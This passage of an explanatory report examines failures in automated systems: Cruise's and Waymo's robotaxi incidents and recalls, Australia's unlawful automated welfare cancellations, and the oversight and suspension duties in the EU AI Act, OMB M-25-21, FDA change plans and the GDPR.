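In August 2023 the CPUC authorised Cruise and Waymo to operate driverless cars in San Francisco, KQED reported. Less than two months later, a human driver there hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed it for the law firm's report. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the report's findings. The Cruise car's sensors detected the first collision, and the car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that the software could not have predicted the accident.

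The car then stopped. Its software had detected a person, but according to Fortune (2024) it classified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over. The car dragged the woman, who was pinned between its wheels, for 20 feet and severely injured her. Fox Business reported that Exponent traced the decision to three errors: the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop.

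Pulling over is a sensible response to many side impacts, because a car left standing in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. Here the software misjudged the situation, and the car dragged and injured someone as it pulled over. An ordinary stop would have avoided the dragging. Nobody could have reviewed the first impact in time, but the car was stationary before it pulled over, so Cruise could have required it to stay there until an employee had looked through its cameras. That would have blocked a lane for a while, which seems a minor problem when the car has just hit a person.

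### What Cruise left out

Cruise met regulators the next day. The California DMV says in its suspension order that Cruise failed to disclose the pull-over at that meeting. Cruise, summarising the Quinn Emanuel report, says its staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Both accounts could be true, since officials could easily have missed the pull-over in a short video that nobody explained, especially if it did not play properly.

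Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators at those briefings. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) urged some caution about the report, noting that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM and that the report left out GM's internal discussions entirely. Still, the report documented Cruise's internal discussions at length, including much that embarrassed the company.

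On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately and with no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The order cited both the danger from the cars and Cruise's omission of information about the crash, which had made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. A regulator that relies on the operator's account of a crash cannot make a good decision about stopping the fleet if that account omits the worst part.

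In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision. The change could address the dragging, but not the company's poor relations with its regulators. Cruise also cut 24% of its workforce and dismissed nine executives. It never brought back its driverless service, and GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

### A software update and the school buses

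American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars did so, but they also had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that used a new method to predict what other road users would do. With this method, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove past the bus.

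The dates come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected vehicles received a correction between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It did not decide on a recall until 2 December, after every affected car had the new software. This kind of recall is a formal report of a defect and its remedy, and it doesn't require cars to visit a garage.

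Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the rollout. The Austin school district counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the regulator asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Suspending service only during those hours would have removed most of the danger in Austin at little cost. Waymo could also have considered a rollback, since the fault had not appeared before the August release, but its report describes only a new version.

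The new version may not have fully fixed the fault. The NTSB, the federal transport accident investigator, is examining similar incidents in Austin from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall itself because most of the reported incidents had happened after the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. That alone doesn't show that the remedy had little effect, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the remedy had been in use for about a year. Even if the remedy had cut the monthly number of incidents by 80%, slightly more than half of them would have come afterwards. But the remedy was supposed to remove the fault, so even an 80% reduction would have fallen short.

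### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation spiked and staff fell behind, so some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing.

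Waymo has not published the number of staff or requests, but an invented example shows how a workable system can become overloaded. Suppose 800 cars each send one request per hour on average, and staff can answer 1,200 an hour. If the requests are independent, the hourly total has a standard deviation of about 28 (the square root of 800), so chance alone would practically never raise the total from 800 to 1,200.

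A power cut then raises the rate to three requests per hour of driving. At first 2,400 arrive each hour, twice what the staff can answer, and cars begin to queue. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue settles when

moving cars × 3 = 1,200

which leaves 400 cars moving and 400 standing still. Each waits 20 minutes for an answer. Half the fleet is now obstructing traffic, although no car has broken down and the staff are working as fast as ever.

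Waymo could prevent the queue by doubling its staff or halving the number of requests, but a large reserve of staff would be idle nearly all year. Waymo chose to change the software, and Smart Cities Dive reports that a fleet-wide update gave the cars more information about regional power cuts. During the cut itself, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

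The confirmation checks were a reasonable precaution, like the check that could have kept the Cruise car from moving. They failed because the company had only enough staff to help cars that ran into problems separately, and the power cut caused the same problem for hundreds of cars at once.

### Floods and freeway closures

In 2026 Waymo repeatedly responded to faults by narrowing where its cars could drive. On 20 April an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep, but the car slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions gave engineers time to work on a permanent remedy, but their success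 depended on predicting where the water would be. In May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix that April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made operational changes and lifted the restriction, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the zones or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

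On 5 November three cars entered another closed zone, on US Route 101. The next day a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that on 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then halted freeway driving in its other markets too.

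Nobody had reported a collision or injury from these closures, but Waymo had twice returned to freeways before its cars could handle the closures reliably. Total mileage is a poor test of readiness to restart, because the relevant sample size is the number of closures the cars meet. Even if they handled 300 closures without a failure, their true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a fleet that met 100 closures a week could enter about one a week.

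The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The ban is much narrower than the one on Cruise, since Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, losing the freeways could still make trips longer and change their cost.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem the company was still working to fix. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked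 the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these recalls, crash figures suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The most recent peer-reviewed study appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and uses police crash reports and state mileage data to estimate how often people crash in the same areas.

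Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Human Progress lists reductions of 96% for injury crashes at intersections, 92% for crashes with pedestrians and 82% for those with cyclists.

The company was assessing its own product, so outside evidence matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles. Robotaxi companies report minor bumps that most drivers would never report to the police, so the researchers had to judge which crashes were serious enough to count. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives the result as 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix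 and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Local differences in crash reporting may explain some of that gap.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, so its advantage does not come only from having newer cars. Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers do.

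The 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed study are too few to show that robotaxis have a lower death rate than human drivers. US roads have about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if nobody had died during the study, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit at 5.3 per 100 million, about four times the human rate. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about an even chance of covering that distance without a death. Ruling out a rate above 1.25 per 100 million would take 240 million miles without a death, and more if one occurred. City streets may also have a lower death rate than the national average, in which case even more miles would be needed.

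Waymo's later figures show how few serious crashes such comparisons depend on. EVwire reports that, over 220 million miles to March 2026, the company claimed 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or 45 fewer. That implies about 48 expected crashes and three actual ones. With only three crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 82% to 99% because of chance alone, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. Even 82% would be a large improvement, but the figures are the company's own and have not been peer-reviewed.

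A crash rate also averages over software versions and kinds of road. The peer-reviewed study appeared in May 2025, before the release that caused the school-bus fault and before Waymo opened its Californian freeway service. The study counts crashes, so a mile in which a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone still counts as safe.

### Choosing a safe state for a whole fleet

Engineers often call a fallback a "safe state", but whether a response is safe depends on what is happening around the car:

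| Response | Where it makes sense | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over | After a minor side impact in traffic | With a pedestrian under the car |
| Stop and ask for help | At one confusing junction | At dark signals across a city |
| Get out of a bus's way | When a city bus needs to pass | When a school bus has stopped for children |
| Slow down and continue | In shallow water | On a fast road under deep water |

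The software has to understand the situation to choose the right response, yet it often needs a fallback because it has misunderstood what is happening. Designers can reduce this problem by making the most dangerous choices depend on as few inferences as possible. For example, a rule that kept the car still after any contact with a person would work even if the software misjudged the angle of impact. This rule would sometimes leave a car blocking an ambulance, so the operator also needs staff who can answer quickly and a way for emergency crews to move the car.

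Every car with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. Shared software also makes correction fast, as when Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the flood incident. Releasing an update gradually can limit the damage if it is faulty, but this would not have helped in the power cut, which affected cars whose software had been working normally.

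Stopping the whole fleet can be dangerous too, because hundreds of cars need somewhere to go. An operator can reduce the risk by reserving parking places, stopping cars one district at a time and rehearsing with more requests than its staff can handle. California now requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and lets officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company can send that order to every car almost instantly, but cars already stuck in traffic may be unable to follow it.

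## Australian welfare cancellations: suspending a system after the law changed

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss tasks they must do to keep their payments. Its software follows written rules, so its failure shows how oversight can go wrong even without machine learning. In April 2022 Parliament changed the law behind one of those rules, but the software kept applying the old rule for more than two years. Neither the software nor the cases it handled had changed when the problem began, so a drift check would not have detected it.

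In July 2023, officials received a prominent warning about automated welfare decisions when a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported on a scheme known as Robodebt. From 2015, the scheme had demanded repayments from benefit recipients, many of whom owed nothing, based on software that averaged their annual income over the fortnights of the year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the commission's conclusion that removing "the human element" had been a key factor in the harm. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies, and his two investigations in 2025 are the main source for what happened with the TCF.

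### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the TCF. A second agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits and decides on financial penalties. Contractors called employment services providers help most recipients look for work, and also penalise them for missing appointments or applying for too few jobs. The penalties build up in stages:

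1. A provider decides that someone missed a task without a valid reason and records a demerit. The first demerit moves the person from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone.
2. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check that the tasks are manageable. After five in six months, Services Australia makes its own assessment. People who turn out not to be capable of the tasks go back to the Green Zone, and the rest enter the Penalty Zone.
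3. In the Penalty Zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third leads to cancellation, which means four weeks without money and a new application.

People leave the Penalty Zone once they have met every requirement for three months. In mid-2025 the main unemployment payment ranged from $715.10 to $836.50 a fortnight for most recipients, so a cancellation cost someone about $1,430 to $1,670. The Ombudsman cites an estimated poverty line of $978 a fortnight for a single adult, so few recipients would have had savings.

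### One word in the law

Before 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act said that DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, "must" impose the penalty if a person in the Penalty Zone had no reasonable excuse. Officers at Services Australia made these decisions on the secretary's behalf. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security Legislation Amendment (Streamlined Participation Requirements and Other Measures) Act 2022* (2022) replaced "must" with "may" from 8 April 2022. Let F stand for persistent failures, E for a reasonable excuse and D for a decision that cancellation is appropriate in this case. The rule changed from

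cancel if F and not E

to

cancel if F and not E and D.

The government's explanatory memorandum said that cancelling might be inappropriate, for example, if someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

The software kept applying the rule from before the law changed. A Services Australia officer asked the person about the missed task and recorded whether there was a reasonable excuse. If there was none, the software cancelled the payment immediately. The law now also required someone to consider whether to use the discretion not to cancel. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that nobody had done so, and that the cancellations were therefore unlawful.

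The agencies came close to noticing this before the bill reached Parliament. In April 2021 Services Australia asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting on its questions was "critically important". DEWR replied that it intended the bill to support existing processes, not change them, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Within DEWR, the policy team assumed that the lawyers understood how much of the process was automatic, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the amendment meant. The lawyers did not consider how the amendment would affect automated cancellations.

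DEWR's belief had some basis, since the explanatory memorandum also said that processes would stay the same. But it also described the discretion in broad terms, and Parliament had enacted a broad discretion, whatever the drafters intended.

### Ten months from the warning to the pause

The unlawful cancellations continued long after DEWR first heard that there might be a problem:

| Date | What officials knew or did |
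|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter raised the problem |
| March 2024 | DEWR received draft legal advice, which made the risk far more certain |
| 4 July 2024 | The secretary paused these cancellations without a public announcement |
| September 2024 | DEWR received the final advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff briefed the Ombudsman's office |
| 26 February 2025 | The secretary told a Senate committee that 964 people might be affected |
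| 5 June 2025 | DEWR began contacting those people |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) puts the final count at 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. That is an average of about 37 a month. If the rate was steady, around 350 happened after the lawyers' first warning and more than 100 after the draft advice.

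The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk, but concluded that it should have acted soon after March 2024. The costs suggest that stopping earlier would have been reasonable. Each cancellation saved the government about $1,450, which was a month's income for the person affected. A pause would have cost the government roughly $50,000 a month even if every cancellation had been lawful, while DEWR spent about $1.26 billion on its main employment programme in 2024–25. Amsterdam stopped its welfare-screening pilot much faster, with less certainty that anything was wrong.

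Of the unlawful cancellations, 46% affected First Nations people, who made up about 16% of the people using providers. The software cancelled every payment that reached the last step, so this disparity doesn't show that it treated them differently. The disparity could have arisen in the earlier decisions about demerits and excuses, or in the circumstances that made tasks hard to complete. Routine monitoring by group could have revealed the disparity years earlier, and might have led someone to examine the cancellations more closely.

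### Other faults in the same software

The TCF's software also had several programming faults that had nothing to do with the 2022 amendment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists five:

| Fault | Found | Fixed | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, from July 2018 | April 2020 | August–September 2023 | 1,165, together with the next fault |
| Did the same after policy changes in December 2020 | June 2021 | August–September 2023 | Included above |
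| Kept people in the Penalty Zone after staff removed a demerit | February 2024 | April 2024 | 73, who received 99 wrong penalties |
| Put people in the Penalty Zone before their assessment was complete | May 2024 | June 2024 | 88 |
| Started the four-week limit for reconnecting from the wrong notice, which cost people two days | September 2024 | Before October 2026 | Unknown in November 2024 |

The repairs to the first two faults caused the third. None of these numbers is part of the 964, and adding them together could count the same person twice.

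The Ombudsman separately reports that the software cancelled 45 people's payments under section 42AM after the secretary had decided to pause such cancellations. Section 42AM applies when a provider or the software has put someone's payment on hold and the person doesn't "reconnect" within four weeks, for example by attending a new appointment. The secretary paused cancellations under this section on 24 September 2024.

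The Ombudsman gives no dates for the 45 cancellations, but they probably came after that second pause. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, a joint statement by five groups, puts cancellations under the same rules at more than 80,000 in one year. At that rate, there would have been thousands between July and September, far more than 45. If this reading is right, the software went on cancelling a few payments after officials paused it. Agencies should therefore test a pause as they would any other change, by checking that the number of new cancellations is zero.

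DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the system from December 2024 to June 2025. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Deloitte found that the software had become increasingly unstable and more likely to produce flawed decisions, and that its logic did not match the policy or the intent of the law. Some of the harm came from old design flaws, and some from the unexpected effects of successive changes, as with the third fault in the table. Deloitte could give no assurance about the integrity, effectiveness or appropriateness of the software's decisions. These problems were much broader than the one-word problem, which helps explain why the repairs took so long.

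### What stopped and what continued

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) halted the penalties under the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) one at a time, as doubts about one legal power extended to others. DEWR calls each halt a "pause" and uses "suspension" for a temporary hold on a person's payment.

| Penalty | Date of pause | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | On hold |
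| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation and non-payment periods for losing a job through one's own actions | 5 March 2025 | On hold |
| Reduction for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | On hold |
| Payment suspension for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | On hold |

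The fallback was simple because people who would have lost their payments kept them. Services Australia didn't need extra staff to take over the software's decisions, whereas an agency that suspended a system for approving claims would.

The pauses began in 2024 and much of the TCF never stopped, so *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* (Garbutt-Young) is wrong to describe the whole system as paused since 2025. In a notice about one pause, DEWR told providers to keep applying the framework to people who did not meet their obligations. Providers still recorded demerits, and the software still suspended payments. In 2023–24 there were 1,373,295 payment suspensions, affecting 734,220 people. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025) put the number of people affected at nearly 240,000 every three months.

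People whose payments are suspended receive the money in full once they reconnect or give a valid reason, but the delay can leave them unable to pay rent on time. In the Penalty Zone, suspensions took effect immediately, before Services Australia had considered the person's excuse. Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures in that zone between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected about 4,900 (27%). The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that many people had probably lost access to their money without good reason, and recommended giving everyone five days to respond before a suspension.

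DEWR and Services Australia were also slow to tell people about the pauses. In February 2025, seven months after the first one, Services Australia was still sending letters warning recipients of cancellation if they missed another requirement. Recipients who believed them remained under pressure from a penalty that no longer applied. DEWR did not revise its guidelines for providers until June.

### Compensation for past decisions

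The first pause prevented new cancellations for persistent failures but did not help the 964 people who had already lost payments. DEWR reviewed their records and offered compensation only if it concluded that an officer who had used the discretion properly would have kept the payment going. It recommended compensation for 603 people on the records alone. It asked the other 361 for more information; 54 replied, and 37 of them succeeded. DEWR then reviewed the records again and added 11 more people. By 1 December 2025 the total was 651, and 604 of them had received $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445. That is roughly four weeks' payment, with little or nothing for late fees, borrowing or distress, though people could claim for such losses separately.

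DEWR reasoned that some of these people would have lost their payments anyway under a lawful decision, so the error had not harmed them. Compensation schemes often make this kind of comparison. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the cancellations were still unlawful and immediately affected people's ability to afford necessities. He thought the agencies should have asked about all losses at the start, and said it was unfair to make people find evidence about events up to three years old.

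The Ombudsman's argument is stronger, mainly because the agencies caused the gap in the evidence. The law required an officer to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling, but the agencies skipped that step and then asked recipients to supply the missing information. DEWR's letters made this harder, since the first one did not say when the cancellation had happened. It is unsurprising that 307 of the 361 people sent nothing.

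A larger compensation programme began in October 2026. DEWR is using its records to identify people who may have lost money through incorrect cancellations, and is inviting them in batches to claim for financial and non-financial losses. Nobody knows how many will qualify. Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally, but this is not an official figure. The number who lost money as a result could be much smaller. For example, someone whose four weeks ended two days early might not have reconnected in those two days anyway.

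### The restart in October 2026

On 4 August 2026, DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, set out a plan to bring the penalties back in stages in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026). Two of the penalties would resume on 26 October, provided that DEWR successfully completed its assurance work and software testing. The rest would wait until DEWR had put safeguards in place, including human involvement in key decisions, which he expected it to do in the first quarter of 2027. The Point (2026) reported that the government had set aside $44 million to repair the TCF, largely for human decision-makers.

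The first two penalties resumed on schedule. DEWR says it has corrected the dates in the four-week calculation and repaired the notices that tell people to reconnect. Providers must now complete training before they can use the compliance functions. Before suspending a payment, they must also declare that they are satisfied the recipient refused work. Recipients have five business days to respond before a suspension starts. If this period applies to everyone, it meets the Ombudsman's objection to immediate suspensions.

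DEWR also deleted all recorded failures and lifted all payment suspensions before the restart. This was a sensible precaution, because a correct rule can still produce a wrong cancellation if it relies on an invalid demerit.

The order of the restart is harder to defend. Cancellations for persistent failures, which numbered about 37 a month, are still waiting for human decision-makers. If the advocates' figure is right, the kind that has resumed was about 180 times as common. At that rate, a 1% error rate would mean about 800 wrong cancellations a year, almost twice the annual number of unlawful ones between 2022 and 2024. Duggan's statement made the restart depend on successful testing but did not specify what error rate would count as success.

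The two sides also disagree about who makes these decisions. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, says the resumed rules allow cancellations "without human oversight". DEWR's list of safeguards doesn't settle the matter, because it includes a declaration by the provider before a payment suspension for refusing work but no similar step before a cancellation. Duggan promises human involvement where the law requires it, which leaves room for automatic decisions elsewhere.

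### The missing protections framework

The 2022 Act also required DEWR's secretary to issue a digital protections framework, a set of binding rules on natural justice, human rights, bias, transparency, privacy and accessibility in online employment services. DEWR worked on a draft during 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt report, it put the draft aside to wait for a government-wide policy on automated decisions.

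The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted the wish for consistency but not the delay, because the secretary could have issued the framework and revised it later. DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when cancellations resumed. Automated penalties therefore returned before the protections were in place, more than four years after Parliament had asked for them.

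### The case for abolition

The five groups behind the October statement want the government to abolish the TCF, including payment suspensions, and to give full back pay to everyone who lost money unlawfully. They argue that the penalties deepen poverty and cause people to miss rent and meals without helping them find work. They say that DEWR has not shown how its new processes prevent unlawful decisions, and that callers to its helpline routinely wait more than three hours. Long waits matter for the restart because people need to reach someone quickly to challenge a payment suspension before it becomes a cancellation.

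DEWR says the TCF connects people to job opportunities and that the department has a duty to run the system Parliament enacted. Its officials can pause a function they believe is operating unlawfully, but only the government and Parliament can decide whether Australia should have such penalties. The repairs can't resolve this dispute, because the groups would still object to taking away the income of someone below the poverty line even if every cancellation were lawful.

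Some of the Ombudsman's evidence supports the groups' doubts about the purpose of the penalties, although he does not call for abolition. He points out that Australian unemployment is close to the lowest level that economists think is possible without rising inflation, so many recipients are unlikely to find lasting work however hard they try. In July–September 2024, Services Australia found that 51% of the people it assessed could not do the tasks their providers had set.

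### Tracing each rule to the law

Before each release, DEWR checked that its software followed the "business rules", DEWR's own description of what the system should do. Those rules still required cancellation when there was no reasonable excuse, so the software passed. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions that legislation did not support, but its staff also assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful.

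The alternative is a register that records, for each automated rule, the section of law that authorises it, the wording in force, the date someone last checked the rule against that wording, and the person responsible. When Parliament amends a section, staff can search for every rule that depends on it and treat those rules as unverified until someone has compared them with the new wording. Staff searching for section 42AF(2) would have found the automatic cancellation, and the reviewer would have had to say who was now deciding whether to cancel.

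Staff can then write test cases from the law instead of from the business rules:

| Third failure in the Penalty Zone | What the law required from April 2022 | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable excuse | Keep paying | Kept paying |
| No reasonable excuse | Have someone decide whether to cancel | Cancelled immediately |

The second test would have failed on the day the amendment took effect in April 2022. It has to run when the law changes as well as when the software does, because nobody was changing the cancellation software at the time. Rare errors require large samples to find, but this one affected all 985 cancellations, so an auditor could have found it by comparing a single case with the amended Act.

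A register would also have exposed the error in the four-week limit, because the law specifies which notice starts the four weeks. It would have helped less with the third fault, for which repeating old tests after each repair was the better protection.

It also depends on people reading the amendments carefully. DEWR's staff knew that "must" had become "may" and believed the change made no practical difference. With a register, they might have had to write that belief next to the automatic cancellation, where a lawyer or someone at Services Australia would have had a better chance of spotting the contradiction.

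Once these penalties resume, DEWR will also need to review a sample of officers' reasons, because recipients would be no better off if officers approved every cancellation without thinking.

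## What the rules require: monitoring, override and withdrawal

Australian officials waited ten months after the first legal warning before they paused unlawful cancellations, and the Ombudsman had to judge afterwards when they should have acted. Elsewhere, legislators and regulators have tried to settle in advance who must watch a system and when its use must stop. Four instruments show the main approaches:

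- the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk
- M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum to US federal agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees them for the president
- predetermined change control plans, with which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a range of later updates to medical software in advance
- the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 22 gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions

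| | AI Act | M-25-21 | FDA change plans | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI | "High-impact" AI in federal agencies | Medical devices whose makers request a plan | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects |
| What to watch | Performance and risks in use | Performance, harm, and changes in the system, data or setting | The measures named in the plan | Not specified |
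| Who may override | Trained staff with authority | Trained staff, as the agency decides | Not covered | Someone with authority to change the decision |
| When to stop | When use may pose an unacceptable risk | When the agency does not follow the required practices | An update that fails the plan's tests stays unreleased | When a regulator orders it |
| Whom to tell | Supplier and regulator | OMB and the public | FDA, about deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | The person affected |
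| On breach | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | The agency must stop using the AI | The maker needs new clearance to sell the changed device | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |

### Which systems count

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, policing and decisions about public benefits. A supplier can argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, but must document its reasons and register the system. This exception does not cover systems that profile people.

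OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) uses a different test. AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects. The memorandum presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including crime forecasts, benefit eligibility and fraud detection. Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's high-impact status. However, an agency can argue in writing that a score is not a principal basis because it is only one factor among several.

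Neither instrument covers software that only carries out rules people wrote. OMB explicitly excludes such software, and the AI Act's preamble does much the same, although expert systems that draw their own inferences can still count as AI. So the Australian software that cancelled payments would probably have fallen outside both. The GDPR makes no such distinction, but an Australian officer had assessed each person's excuse before the software cancelled the payment, so lawyers could have argued about whether the decision was solely automated.

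### The provider and the deployer

The AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses it. A city that builds its own system, as Amsterdam did, is both provider and deployer.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

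Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer remains free to organise its own resources, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text. The Act sets no limit on workload. A provider could therefore supply a working override button to a deployer that gives its staff 30 seconds per case, and a regulator would have to decide whether that counted as "necessary support".

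Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, and Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system in use and pass on relevant information. This division makes sense because each can see something the other can't. With the health score that predicted cost, a hospital had the records that showed how ill its patients were, while the manufacturer could check whether the same pattern appeared nationally.

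The deployer has the strictest duty. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to suspend a system, and inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay, when it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk. The Act defines this as a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable for the system's purpose. An ordinary error rate need not trigger a suspension, but the deployer does not have to wait for proof of a risk. By this standard, Australia's draft legal advice of March 2024 would have been enough to trigger a suspension. However, Article 26 does not require the deployer to prepare a fallback or set conditions for restarting.

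Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deployer must tell the provider immediately, and the provider normally has up to 15 days to report to the regulator. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months would often be too short. In 2025, Australian officials were still reviewing cancellations from 2022, and gaps in their records left many people without compensation.

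An organisation that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model becomes that system's provider, although it may know little about the model. The Act therefore requires the organisation and the model's supplier to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. Once this duty takes effect, regulators will be able to fine suppliers that break it. The Act does not specifically require the agreement to cover notice of model updates, so a customer worried about a change like the one to GPT-4o should ask for it.

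### The delay and the missing standards

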